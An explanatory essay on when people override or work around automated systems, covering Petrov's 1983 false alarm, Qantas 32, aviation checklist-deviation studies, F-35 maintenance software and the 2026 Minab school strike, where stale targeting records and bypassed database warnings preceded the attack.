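Most of this account comes from Petrov himself and from General Yuri Votintsev, who commanded Soviet missile defences and helped make the incident public in the 1990s. Petrov said his superiors reprimanded him for failing to describe the incident in the duty log, a record that might have settled several questions. Accounts differ on whether he notified his superiors during the alarm. Votintsev said he was the first to hear Petrov's report, which suggests that Petrov did report the incident but doesn't establish exactly when.

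*The Man Who Saved the World*, a short account from NTI, a group that works to reduce nuclear risks, attributes the decision to a "gut feeling" that Petrov followed despite protocol. The three reasons he gave make it sound more like a calculation. Both versions may be partly true. Petrov gave his reasons after he knew he had been right, so hindsight may have made them tidier, but he knew at the time that the computers had reported only five missiles and that the system was new.

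It is also unclear how far he departed from his orders. He disobeyed them if they required him to pass on every alarm as an attack, but if they required him to report attacks, judging whether the alarm was real was arguably part of his job. Votintsev said that Petrov's "correct actions" had been "duly noted", and the reprimand Petrov described was for paperwork. This suggests that his commanders did not see him as having defied them, though they never gave him the reward he said Votintsev had promised. Petrov thought that rewarding him would have meant punishing the people responsible for the faulty system.

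Bruce Blair, an expert on Cold War nuclear strategy, thought the 1983 incident was the closest the United States had come to accidental nuclear war. Soviet leaders had feared a surprise attack since at least 1981. Oleg Kalugin, a former KGB head of foreign counter-intelligence, said the danger was that they would decide to strike first.

But Petrov could not launch missiles, and reporting an attack would not have launched them automatically. Senior officers and political leaders would still have had to decide. They could have noticed that five missiles was a strange number, and their radar would have shown nothing. Petrov's report of a false alarm prevented a war only if all of these people would otherwise have believed the warning and acted on it before radar could contradict it. Petrov clearly removed one step on the way to a nuclear launch. A launch was possible in 1983, but nobody can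 say how likely it was, so NTI is right to say only that he "may" have saved the world.

### Qantas 32: a burst engine and a queue of checklists

On 4 November 2010, Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380 with 469 people on board, left Singapore for Sydney. About four minutes after takeoff, a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the failure to an oil pipe that the engine's manufacturer, Rolls-Royce, had made with too thin a wall. The pipe cracked and leaked oil, which caught fire and heated the disc until it broke away from its shaft.

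According to the ATSB's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure overhead Batam Island, Indonesia* (2013), engine fragments damaged about 650 wires. These were in two bundles, one along the front of the left wing and one under the fuselage. The second carried backup wiring for some of the same systems as the first, so several systems lost both their main and backup wiring at once. The left wing was also leaking fuel.

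The A380's electronic centralised aircraft monitor, or ECAM, tracks its systems and displays a checklist for each fault it detects, with the most urgent first. While one pilot flies, the other reads out each step, carries it out and marks it as done. Airbus expects crews to finish one procedure before starting the next. The burst damaged many systems, and the captain, Richard de Crespigny, estimated in Flight Safety Australia's *QF32 and the black swan* (2012) that there were more than 120 checklists.

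The aircraft was controllable and had plenty of fuel, so the crew circled near Singapore while they worked through the list. The first round took about 50 minutes. The table shows how they handled some of the instructions.

| Instruction | What the crew did | What investigators found |
|---|---|---|
| Shut down the damaged engine | Shut it down | Its turbine disc had burst |
| Discharge its two fire bottles | Tried each twice, with no confirmation | One bottle had discharged |
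| Transfer fuel during the engine-failure procedure | Started a transfer | Damage had disabled much of the transfer system |
| Transfer more fuel | Declined | One damaged tank lost about 5 tonnes in flight |
| Shut down the "green" hydraulic system | Followed the instruction | The system had lost no fluid |
| Disconnect two "yellow" hydraulic pumps | Followed it after a discussion | This system had lost no fluid either |

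The crew declined further fuel transfers because they did not know whether the fuel system was intact. The second officer had walked into the cabin to look at the wing and seen a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. A passenger who was also a Qantas pilot pointed out that the leak was visible on the entertainment system, which showed the view from a tail camera.

The ATSB's account of the damage supports their caution. At one point fuel moved out of the right outer tank while fuel in the left outer tank stayed trapped. If the crew had later used an emergency transfer from the tail tank, about half of that fuel would have gone into the leaking tank. The aircraft could also tolerate uneven tanks, since the pilots kept control at every fuel imbalance they tried in simulator tests after the accident.

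The crew were equally suspicious of the hydraulic instructions but chose to follow them. The damage was on the left side, where the engines powered the green system, so they wondered why ECAM was also reporting faults in the yellow system, which the right engines powered. They checked the engine and hydraulic displays and concluded that ECAM was probably working. The recorded data shows that they then carried out the yellow-system procedure.

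De Crespigny has since written on the website for his book, QF32 (2012), that some of the checklists the crew followed were wrong. Damaged sensors and wiring made it look as if the green hydraulic system had lost its fluid and pressure, so the crew shut it down unnecessarily. Airbus told the ATSB that every ECAM message was valid because it reflected an actual condition of the aircraft. The two views are largely compatible, because losing the ability to monitor the hydraulic fluid is a real fault even if the fluid is still there.

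Following the checklist reduced the pilots' control of the aircraft. When the green system lost pressure, they could no longer use the outermost ailerons or five more of the spoilers, the panels on top of the wing that help the aircraft roll and slow down. They also had to lower the landing gear by gravity. They still had enough control to land, partly because one of the right engines kept the yellow system at full pressure.

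The ATSB concluded that the crew acted "in accordance with standard operating procedures and practices". They completed most of the checklists, so declining the fuel transfers was closer to ordinary discretion than to a workaround. De Crespigny told Flight Safety Australia that the crew did not carry out any checklist immediately and "discussed everything". He tried to concentrate on what still worked, according to another Flight Safety Australia article, an approach he took from the NASA flight director during the Apollo 13 emergency.

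This evidence also has a gap. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of audio. One engine would not shut down after landing, so the recorder kept running and overwrote the crew's discussion of the checklists. The ATSB reconstructed the sequence from other recorded data and the pilots' memories.

### The landing calculation

The extra pilots in the cockpit used a landing program on a spare laptop to find out whether the aircraft could stop on Singapore's 4,000-metre runway. They entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, 391 tonnes. The program gave no result because the calculated distance was longer than the runway. They then entered the actual weight, about 41 tonnes more, and the program calculated that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare.

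A heavier aircraft should need more runway. The program multiplied the normal distance by a factor for each failure, and it also had a safety margin to allow for differences between pilots. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied the margin to every failure. Above that weight, it applied the margin only once. If D is the normal distance, f₁ to f₉ are the nine failure factors and k is the safety margin, the two calculations were

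at or below maximum weight: k⁹ × D × f₁ × … × f₉

above maximum weight: k × D × f₁ × … × f₉.

Apart from the change in D, the first answer is k⁸ times the second. If the margin were 10%, for example, k⁸ would be about 2.1, so the program would more than double the distance for the lighter aircraft. The ATSB warned that this could lead a crew to delay landing or divert to another airport when the nearest one was safe. Airbus corrected the program in 2011.

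This crew got a more useful answer by giving the computer a more accurate number, unlike a pilot who enters a false wind. But the crew did not know that the brakes on the left wing's landing gear had failed, so the answer still relied on incomplete information. De Crespigny says that with correct data the program would have shown that they could not stop in time. Airbus's later analysis found that maximum braking would have stopped the aircraft in 2,300 metres. That suggests the runway was long enough and the program was too cautious, but the crew could not have known this in the air.

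Before the approach, the crew tested at 4,000 feet how the aircraft handled as they slowed it and extended the flaps, which de Crespigny called a "dress rehearsal". If they had started to lose control, they could have sped up and partly retracted the flaps. On the real approach they got two low-speed alerts, and the captain added thrust each time. A stall warning sounded just before touchdown. The aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway, largely because the crew had not kept the brakes at maximum.

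Fuel was still leaking near very hot brakes. The captain kept the passengers on board while firefighters covered the fuel with foam, then had them leave by stairs on the right side. Cabin crew stayed at the other doors, ready to release the escape slides if a fire started. The ATSB thought this was probably safer than an immediate evacuation.

Five pilots were in the cockpit, two more than normal for this route. Besides the captain, first officer and second officer, the flight carried a check captain assessing de Crespigny and a senior colleague supervising the check captain. Together they had about 72,000 flying hours. De Crespigny says any Qantas crew would have done as well. He may be right, but a crew of three would have had fewer people to inspect the damage and work on the landing calculation while two pilots flew and handled ECAM.

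### Conditions that helped

Petrov and the Qantas crew could both check the computer's output against independent evidence. Ground radar did not use the satellites' sensors, and the second officer could see the leaking fuel without using the fuel gauges. Such independent evidence is better than the matching missile tracks from two Patriot batteries in 2003, which may have come from the same interference.

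The Qantas crew had much more time than Petrov. They flew for an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst, and every ten minutes they reconsidered whether to keep working through the checklists or land. De Crespigny said he would have landed at once if the wing had been on fire. Petrov had only minutes, and waiting for the radar used up some of the warning time the satellites were meant to provide.

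Expertise helped when it was specific to the system in use. Petrov was an engineer who knew the satellite network's weaknesses, and de Crespigny had studied the A380's hydraulics and computer networks in detail. The captain of AirAsia 8501 had more flying hours than de Crespigny, but no Airbus document available to him described what pulling the breakers would do in flight. Despite their knowledge, the Qantas crew still shut down a working hydraulic system.

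The safest choices available to Petrov and the Qantas 32 crew were also reversible. The Qantas crew could transfer fuel later if they found that the tanks were sound, but they could not recover fuel that had leaked out. The Lion Air 043 crew could likewise cut the trim power again after restoring it. Petrov could have corrected his report if missiles had appeared on radar, whereas nobody could recall a nuclear missile after launch. But if the attack had been real, his correction might have come too late for Soviet leaders to respond.

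### When doubting the computer is wrong

In 2001 the pilots of Air Transat flight 236, an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic, noticed that they had less fuel than expected. According to the Portuguese investigation report, quoted on the aviation website Code7700, both decided it was a computer fault because they saw no other sign of a leak and had received no other warnings from ECAM, the aircraft's monitoring system. They then fed fuel from the good side to the leaking engine, where it poured overboard. They did not seriously consider a leak until about seven tonnes of fuel remained. Both engines eventually stopped, and the pilots glided to a landing in the Azores.

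Like Petrov, these pilots had an alarming reading and no confirmation, and concluded that the computer was wrong. But the lack of other ECAM warnings was poor evidence, because those warnings would have come from the same monitoring system they distrusted. The pilots also acted inconsistently with their theory by transferring fuel, which, as Code7700 points out, was unnecessary if the problem was only in the computers.

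The Petrov and Qantas 32 cases became famous because they ended well, so they cannot show how often people are right when they overrule a machine. If the five missiles had been real, Petrov's three reasons would have looked like complacency. Dismissing every small attack would have left the Soviet Union open to one, and always waiting for radar confirmation would have made the satellites pointless.

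Automation also deserves some of the credit for the outcome of Qantas 32. The autopilot flew the aircraft for most of the time the pilots spent on the checklists, and the ATSB found that the aircraft had enough backup systems to keep flying safely. The Flight Safety Foundation's *Video Interviews With Crew of Qantas Flight 32* (2011) credits the captain and crew with preventing a catastrophe. They did make good decisions, but the autopilot gave them the time they needed to do so.

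After the 1983 alarm, the Soviets began checking the satellites' warnings against another satellite in a different orbit. This gave later duty officers a second source of evidence before radar could detect any missile, so they did not have to rely as much on a guess about American war plans.

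## How common workarounds are when nothing goes wrong

The cases so far drew attention because they ended in accidents. Some researchers have studied days when nothing went wrong, by watching ordinary flights, reading recorder data from aircraft that landed safely and interviewing mechanics.

### Sixty airline flights

The NASA study *Checklists and Monitoring in the Cockpit* (Dismukes and Berman, 2010) covered 60 ordinary flights at three airlines. Berman, an airline pilot, studied the manual for each aircraft type. He then sat in the spare cockpit seat and noted every deviation from the manual that he could see, however small, counting 899 across the 60 flights.

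| Type of task | Deviations | Average per flight | Share the pilots caught or discussed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using checklists | 194 | 3.2 | 14% |
| Monitoring, including required callouts | 391 | 6.5 | 6% |
| Operating the aircraft | 314 | 5.2 | 35% |
| All | 899 | 15.0 | 18% |

Every flight in Dismukes and Berman's study had at least one deviation, and one had 38. But pilots have many chances to deviate. One airline's checklists had 197 items, and Dismukes and Berman estimated the error rate per opportunity at probably well under 1%. On the roughly half of flights where they traced the consequences, 89% of deviations had no visible effect, 9% put the aircraft in a state it should not have been in, such as flying at the wrong speed, and 2% led to further deviations.

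About a third of the time, the monitoring pilot missed the required callout that the aircraft had 1,000 feet to go before leveling off. A chime sounds at almost the same moment, so pilots often let it prompt them. This does no harm unless someone has set the automation incorrectly and the chime never sounds.

Berman usually could not tell whether a deviation was deliberate. A captain who doesn't call for a checklist may have been distracted, or may habitually leave it to the first officer. Some deviations were sensible, such as delaying a callout to listen to a controller. The 899 deviations therefore include slips, harmless shortcuts, good judgement and workarounds in unknown proportions. The count is probably low, because the crews knew he was watching and he sometimes missed things while writing.

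Airlines run similar observations, called line operations safety audits, in which observers do try to judge intent. NTSB's *Runway Overrun During Rejected Takeoff* (2015) cites audits of more than 20,000 flights between 1996 and 2013, in which 49% of flights included at least one intentional departure from procedure. But an intentional departure isn't necessarily a workaround. A pilot may recite a checklist from memory to save a minute, even when nothing obstructs him from following the procedure.

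Audits can also record the problems that pilots correct. The PARC/CAST Flight Deck Automation Working Group, the joint government and industry group whose 2013 report warned about pilots' fading skills, analysed audit data alongside accident and incident reports. The report discusses managing malfunctions as part of normal operating experience and lists pilots among the people who reduce risk.

### Comparing accidents with safe flights

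Suppose one flight in a million crashes, and investigators find a certain deviation in 60% of the crashes. Let a be the share of crashes with the deviation and s the share of safe flights with it. Because crashes are rare, the risk on flights with the deviation, divided by the risk on flights without it, is very nearly

(a / s) ÷ ((1 − a) / (1 − s)).

The table keeps a at 60% and changes only s.

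| Safe flights with the deviation | Crashes per million flights with it | Crashes per million flights without it | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 60 | 0.4 | About 150 |
| 50% | 1.2 | 0.8 | 1.5 |
| 75% | 0.8 | 1.6 | 0.5 |

The accident reports would look the same in all three cases. If half of safe flights have the deviation, finding it in 60% of crashes is weak evidence that it causes them. Among 20 crashes, 12 would have the deviation instead of the expected ten, and chance alone would produce 12 or more about a quarter of the time. Bad weather or a rushed schedule could also make both the deviation and a crash more likely. Still, at these rates, flights with the deviation crash 1.5 times as often as flights without it, which can matter when the deviation is so common. If the deviation caused all of that difference, eliminating it would prevent a fifth of all crashes.

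A deviation found on only 1% of safe flights but on many accident flights is much more suspicious, and chance could not plausibly explain the difference. But even a huge difference doesn't prove cause, because people take unusual actions when something has already gone wrong. Boeing 737 pilots almost never need to cut power to the trim motor on a normal flight, but the crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 did so shortly before they crashed. Cutting the power would therefore be strongly associated with crashes, even though it was part of the remedy.

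Few studies compare accident flights with uneventful ones. Dismukes and Berman cite a 1994 NTSB study of airline accidents blamed on crews, in which 55% of the flights were running late, a considerably higher share than in a sample of flights without accidents. But in Dismukes and Berman's own study, late flights had no more deviations than punctual ones. The NTSB study also found poor monitoring, or failure to challenge a colleague's error, in 84% of the accidents. That figure alone does not show that monitoring was worse on the accident flights, because the 60 uneventful flights in Dismukes and Berman's study averaged more than six monitoring lapses each.

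Differences in definition can also make a comparison misleading. In their 2008 talk *Checklists, Monitoring, and Multitasking in Cockpit Operations*, Dismukes and Berman reported that crews had forgotten a flight-critical task in five of 27 major US accidents attributed mainly to crew error. On the 60 observed flights, pilots set up a system wrongly 62 times and caught 32 of those errors. But many of the 62 errors were much less serious than taking off without flaps, so the accident and observed-flight figures cannot be compared as a ratio.

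Dismukes and Berman found the deviations on ordinary flights "remarkably similar" to the errors in accident reports. But many of the accidents involved a sudden threat, such as a violent change of wind or a false stall warning just after takeoff, and none of the 60 crews on the ordinary flights faced one. In most of the accidents Dismukes and Berman had studied earlier, several problems also happened to coincide.

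### Landing from an unstable approach

An approach is unstable if the aircraft is too fast, too high or otherwise not ready to land by a set height, usually 500 or 1,000 feet. Most airlines then require the crew to abandon the landing and try again.

Eleven of the 60 approaches that Berman watched were unstable at some point. Two crews corrected the problem before reaching the set height. Of the other nine, one abandoned the landing and eight carried on. The NTSB cites airline data showing that crews continued 97% of unstable approaches. These figures date from around 2010, so they may not describe airlines today.

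A rule that crews break so often may be too strict. Five of the eight crews who continued the approach had the aircraft stable by 500 feet, and Dismukes and Berman wonder whether a 1,000-foot limit is realistic. But they note that unstable approaches were central to several major accidents, and that landing safely on long runways can teach pilots to misjudge the risk on a short one. They object most to airlines that officially demand exact compliance but expect crews to deviate from the rule to save time and fuel.

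### Bedford: the check the crew almost never made

On 31 May 2014, a Gulfstream G-IV business jet tried to take off from Bedford, Massachusetts, with its flight controls locked. It ran off the end of the runway and burned in a ravine, killing all seven people on board.

The jet had a gust lock, which stops wind from damaging the control surfaces while the aircraft is parked. The crew should have released it before starting the engines, then moved each control through its full range as a check, but they did neither. A mechanical stop should have kept the throttles almost closed while the lock was on, but in tests on nine other G-IVs, the throttles moved three to four times as far as intended. The manufacturer had reviewed drawings to show that the design met the rules, and the FAA had accepted this without a functional test.

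The captain noticed that the throttles would not move normally but continued. When he tried to raise the nose, he realised the lock was on. The crew could still have stopped on the paved surface if they had begun within about 11 seconds. Instead, after about six seconds, one of them pulled a handle that cuts hydraulic power to the controls.

The flight manual prescribed that handle for a jammed control, but some G-IV pilots also used it in a workaround that Gulfstream had not approved. If a crew started the engines with the lock on, hydraulic pressure could hold the lock in place, and using the handle to cut the pressure freed it. NTSB tests showed that this worked on a parked or slowly taxiing aircraft, but at 150 knots the airflow pressed so hard on the tail that releasing the lock would have taken about 189 pounds of force. A contract pilot who had flown with the crew told investigators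 that he knew of pilots using the workaround, according to the trade publication AIN (2015), but he did not say whether they included this crew. The NTSB thought the failed attempt to free the controls was one reason the crew braked too late.

The aircraft's recorder held data from 176 takeoffs by the same two pilots over nine months, 175 of them before the accident. The pilots made a complete control check before only two of those 175 takeoffs, and the NTSB gives the omission rate as 98%. They checked one or two of the three main controls before another 16. Before the remaining 157 takeoffs (90%), they did not fully check any control.

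The NTSB concluded from this consistency that the omission was intentional and habitual. But the contract pilot said that the captain had made complete checks on all their flights together. If he remembered correctly, the habit may have been specific to the two accident pilots, who flew almost exclusively with each other. The NTSB suggests that such pairs can drift from standard procedure together, while airline pilots regularly fly with new colleagues who expect them to follow it. Familiarity also has advantages, since the crews in Berman's study deviated more often on their first day together than later.

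This crew skipped the check before almost every takeoff, so skipping it cannot explain why one takeoff ended differently from the rest. The elevators moved freely on all 175 earlier takeoffs, so the lock was off. The check mattered only on the night they forgot to release the lock, and their earlier takeoffs could not have taught them that it mattered. Even if they tried to take off with the lock on once in every 1,000 attempts, they would have an 84% chance of completing 175 takeoffs without trouble.

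### The same check across business aviation

The NTSB found no data on how often other business crews made the check, so it asked the National Business Aviation Association (NBAA) to find out. NBAA collected recorder data from 143,756 flights by 379 aircraft between 2013 and 2015 and published the results in *Business Aviation Compliance With Manufacturer-Required Flight-Control Checks Before Takeoff* (2016).

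| Check before takeoff | Flights | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Complete | 118,375 | 82.34% |
| Partial | 22,458 | 15.62% |
| None | 2,923 | 2.03% |

The association's headline figure is the 17.66% of flights with an incomplete check or none, but the 2.03% with no check at all is more relevant to the danger at Bedford. The G-IV's lock holds all three main controls, so a pilot who tries to move even one of them fully will discover it, and skipping the check can leave it unnoticed. If every accident of this kind follows a takeoff with no check, and 2.03% of all takeoffs have none, then a takeoff with no check carries 1 / 0.0203, or about 49, times the average risk. Bedford was not the only such accident. In a safety alert, the NTSB counted four accidents in two years in which pilots tried to fly with control locks in place.

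The share of flights with no check fell from 2.80% before the accident to 1.47% afterwards. Some of that fall may have had other causes, because the rate was highest, at 6.29%, in the first month of the data. Partial checks did not become significantly rarer. In the last three months of 2015, after the NTSB's final report, 17.58% of flights still lacked a full check, almost exactly the earlier average.

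The association blames complacency and a lack of discipline. That may be right for many crews, but others may have forgotten the check after an interruption, and it is impossible to tell from the data how many. A pilot who stops just short of full travel also fails the test. The association found that manufacturers describe the check differently. But only about 1% of business operators had a programme for monitoring flight data, and they are probably more careful than most, so the true rate could well be higher.

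### F-35 mechanics and their spreadsheets

F-35 fighter mechanics have a more persistent reason to improvise. They rely on the Autonomic Logistics Information System (ALIS), software that manages maintenance, spare parts and mission planning. Many parts have an electronic record that includes how much life they have left. If a record is missing or wrong, ALIS signals that the aircraft should not fly, even when mechanics know the part is sound and correctly fitted.

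GAO's *Weapon System Sustainment* (2020) draws on visits to five of the ten US bases with F-35s. Users at all five reported problems with the electronic records for parts. One base had between 0 and 400 of these problems a week over six months in 2019. Pentagon inspectors had found that 213 of 263 spare parts delivered to one base in June 2018 lacked electronic records.

Squadron leaders could decide to fly an aircraft that ALIS indicated should be grounded, and at one base they commonly did so with more than 20 records missing or wrong. Because they had that authority, this was closer to discretion than to a workaround. But users at all five bases did work around the system, tracking information such as inspection deadlines outside ALIS because they did not always trust its data. One base estimated that this tracking took 5,000 to 10,000 hours a year, roughly the work of three to five full-time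 people. Another had 20 people working full time on ALIS problems.

This extra work kept aircraft flying that faulty data would have grounded. But users warned that someone could overlook an important entry in a spreadsheet, and that people who constantly ignore false alerts could ignore a real one. GAO does not link any accident to these practices. Its figures for hours and missing records each come from a single base, so they are better evidence of how bad the problem could get than of its average size.

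The Defense Department has been upgrading ALIS since January 2020 and is replacing it with the Operational Data Integrated Network, or ODIN. The transition was still under way in February 2026, when Lockheed Martin received a $47.6 million order that covers part of it (Military & Aerospace Electronics, *Lockheed Martin to handle logistics and mission planning software for F-35 jet*, 2026). In April 2026 the department showed GAO that it now measures ODIN's performance and its effect on the fleet, as GAO first recommended for ALIS in 2014. GAO did not report in its update whether mechanics still use their spreadsheets.

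GAO's *F-35 Sustainment* (2026) reports that the share of time F-35s could fly at least one of their missions fell from 67% in fiscal 2021 to 44% in fiscal 2025. It attributes the fall mainly to problems with spare parts, slow repairs, corrosion, and new aircraft that arrived without finished software, so the fleet's overall condition does not show how common workarounds are either.

F-35 pilots have a workaround that is even harder to count. When the aircraft's mission systems become unstable, a pilot may have to reset them in flight. The Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E) warns in its fiscal 2025 review, *F-35 Lightning II*, that these resets could have severe consequences in combat. The aircraft's logistics system, ALIS, cannot log them automatically, and pilots have tended to underreport them after landing, so the official reliability figures miss many of them. The office wants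 ALIS's replacement, ODIN, to record every reset. Without that count, nobody can work out how often a reset is harmless.

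## The Minab school strike in 2026 and the bypassed targeting warnings

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab, killing more than 150 people, most of them children. US military records still listed the building as part of a naval base, and unnamed sources say that senior commanders bypassed warnings that such records were out of date. Nobody seems to have checked what the building was before the launch, whereas a mechanic can at least inspect the part when F-35 squadron leaders fly an aircraft that ALIS indicates should be grounded.

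### The strike and the official response

Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths in war, reconstructed the morning from Iranian interviews and other sources. After news of the war reached the school, teachers began calling parents to collect their children, but many families had half an hour or less before the first missile struck at about 11:20. The second followed within about a minute. According to a Red Crescent doctor, it hit the area of the prayer room, where staff had taken a group of pupils for safety.

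Airwars has identified 157 of the dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. A UN fact-finding mission gave the same figures in September, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

Iranian figures have varied more. Officials told The New York Times (2026) in March that at least 175 people had died, while state media reported 168. In April the local prosecutor lowered the toll to 156, made up of 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a pharmacy technician and a six-month-old fetus. Older numbers still circulate. Cohen's July report for CNN, *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, attributes to state media a count of 168 children and 14 adults, which would make 182. Airwars' total is the best supported because the group has a name for every person in it.

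The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. According to Stewart and Ali (2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), Reuters first reported on 5 March that an initial military inquiry had found that US forces were likely responsible. Two days later President Trump told reporters, "It was done by Iran." But experts identified missile fragments from the site as parts of a Tomahawk, and the United States is the only country in the war known to use Tomahawks.

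In May, Admiral Brad Cooper, head of US Central Command, told a congressional committee that the attack "correlated" with a US strike. He also described the site as an active base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), which ran the naval compound next door. *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes* (Lotz, 2026) reports that Trump said in June that "mistakes are made". A month later, he said he did not think there could be a conclusive report.

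Members of Congress say a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the report in April, and that Central Command has held it since. A US official told CNN it needed more work because the failures went back years and involved several layers of the military. In October, Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to withhold it until after the November midterm elections. As of 23 October, the Pentagon had published no findings and announced no release date, according to EconoTimes. Most of what is known about the cause therefore comes from people who spoke anonymously, some of whom may work for organisations that share the blame.

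Central Command also let only a handful of officers see the investigators' interviews, according to CNN's sources. If so, commanders who were still launching strikes on Iran could not learn from them.

The Associated Press' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the UN mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact and ruled out a stray missile or blast from the attack on the base. This fits the preliminary American findings. The missiles hit the building that officers had mistakenly chosen as a target. The mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. Washington did not answer the mission's requests for information, and the White House and the State Department rejected its report.

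### From a database entry to a strike

The military would normally treat a fixed site like the Minab base as a deliberate target, one that officers select in advance. The New York Times and Albergotti's Semafor article, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026), describe how the military usually gets from intelligence to an attack. Albergotti's article relies on former military leaders and others familiar with the campaign.

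| Stage | What happens | Machine learning |
|---|---|---|
| Database entry | The Defense Intelligence Agency labels a site as military | None described |
| Target list | Central Command keeps a list built up over decades, which military lawyers review | None described |
| Update | Intelligence officers check old entries against newer satellite imagery | None described |
| Planning | The Maven Smart System suggests targets and ways to attack them | Yes, including a language model |
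| Final review | People look at each target again 24 to 48 hours before the strike | Computer vision, if a reviewer flags an anomaly |
| Approval | A commander authorises the strike | None |

The Maven Smart System, built by the software company Palantir, combines satellite imagery, radar and other intelligence in one program. Officers can plan a strike by clicking and dragging, so work that once took hours or days now takes minutes. Maven can also help them choose munitions and calculate how much fuel the attack will need.

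Claude, a large language model made by Anthropic, scans and summarises documents for Maven. The New York Times reports that it helps intelligence officers find points of interest but does not directly create targets. Computer-vision software can compare satellite images pixel by pixel to find changes. According to Albergotti, the military mainly uses AI to identify unknown or moving targets rather than to re-examine known, fixed ones.

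Five people familiar with the matter told The Washington Post, in a report carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), that US forces were using Maven in the war. According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's sources said the school was among the sites Maven recommended for attack on the first day.

No published account explains whether a trained model picked out the school or Maven passed on an entry that already had a military label. The answer would affect the fix, because engineers can retrain a model, but a wrong database entry will produce wrong recommendations from any program that relies on it.

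### A record ten years out of date

Satellite images from 2013 show the school building inside the naval compound. By 2016, a fence separated the two. The New York Times found that the watchtowers near the school were gone and that the building had three public entrances and blue and pink walls. A sports field was painted on the asphalt. Reuters found that the school also had a website and an entry in a local business listing.

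An analyst noticed the changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system that was not connected to the main intelligence database, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a partisan newsletter's summary of Bloomberg's investigation. CNN's sources similarly said that a separate surveillance tool had picked up the changes but the finding never reached the database, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

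These may be two descriptions of the same event. If Bloomberg's sources are right, for more than six years the military had information that could have saved the school, but the people choosing targets did not see it. Similarly, the captain of Lion Air 043 reported the most important symptom of his aircraft's fault in a system that the engineer who cleared the aircraft for its last flight was not using.

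The databases had a safeguard against old entries. Xinhua's *知情人士：美袭击伊朗女校因指挥官忽视情报过时警告* (2026), a Chinese-language summary of CNN's reporting, names two databases that indicated that information on the Iranian targets needed updating before use: the Modernized Integrated Database (MIDB) and the Machine-assisted Analytic Rapid-repository System (MARS). Three sources told CNN that senior commanders bypassed these warnings and approved the strikes. Two of the three said the reason was "expediency".

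The same sources described heavy pressure from senior Pentagon officials to produce targets quickly, just before the war and in its first weeks. Staff did not have time to update the information on every target, so they began with missile launchers, aircraft and other mobile targets that posed the most direct threat to US forces. They left old information in place for many lower-priority sites, including the one at Minab.

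It made sense to check the targets in that order, but that did not justify attacking the unchecked ones. Commanders could have removed those from the first day's list. Waiting would have given Iran time to move people and equipment out of its bases once the war began, but the buildings would still have been there.

Nobody has published the rules that applied, so it is impossible to tell whether bypassing the warnings was a workaround. It was one if the rules required commanders to update old intelligence and they skipped the update to meet a deadline. If they had the authority to accept old intelligence, bypassing the warnings was closer to discretion, like the F-35 squadron leaders' decisions to fly.

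The database warnings also differed from the cockpit warnings that pilots silence because so many are false. The information about these targets really was out of date. But most old entries are probably still correct, so a commander in a hurry might treat the warning as a nuisance anyway.

Suppose 1,000 entries carry the warning, and ten of those sites have become civilian since anyone last checked. A commander who ignores the warning will be right about 990 sites and will approve strikes on ten civilian ones. If each check takes half an hour, checking every site would take 500 hours of work, or ten hours for a team of 50. In this invented example, the warning is accurate but of little help to someone short of time, because it is attached to all 1,000 entries and doesn't indicate which ten to check first.

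### Who else could have noticed

Civilian-harm specialists study what surrounds a target, including schools. Bloomberg's sources said that none had assessed the Minab site, and linked this to staff cuts. A letter from the Office of Rep. Crow (2026) to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cites reports that Central Command's civilian-harm staff had shrunk from more than ten people to one. A Pentagon centre that supported such teams had gone from over 30 people to seven. ProPublica reported that the year before the strike, Trump administration officials had also sidelined a Pentagon plan for avoiding civilian deaths.

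A full team might still have missed the school. According to Erfan, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every minute and a half. But the base had been on file for years, so specialists could have reviewed it long before the war, without that rush.

The ordinary reviewers also had a chance to catch the error. According to Albergotti, a reviewer who noticed something odd in the last day or two before a strike would normally ask for computer vision to compare older and newer images. It is unclear whether anyone did. A reviewer looking only at the old file would have had little reason to ask, so the check depended on someone already suspecting the information it was meant to test.

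### The dispute over AI

In March, officials told The New York Times that investigators had considered whether AI was at fault. The officials said new technology was unlikely to have caused the error, which they thought was a human one common in wartime. Albergotti's sources agreed, and blamed the people who gather intelligence and build target lists. He adds that AI would probably not have made this mistake, because software can read far more than an analyst can, and even an internet search could have revealed the school.

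This view has a good precedent from before Maven existed. In 1999, during the Kosovo war, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The CIA had used outdated maps and mistaken the building for the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency, and military planners assumed that the CIA had verified the site. George Tenet, then the agency's director, told Congress that database maintenance had suffered because his workforce was "spread thin".

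Albergotti's point about what AI could have found is weaker as a defence of the system in use. A suitable program might have caught the error, but that does not show that Maven was checking for it.

Bloomberg's investigation in September described a larger role for AI. People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to Erfan, some staff expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, but it did not for Minab.

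If Maven was not designed to look for stale information, the absence of a flag was not evidence that the information about the school was current, just as a missing reply from a faulty IFF system was not evidence to the team on the USS Gettysburg that an aircraft was hostile.

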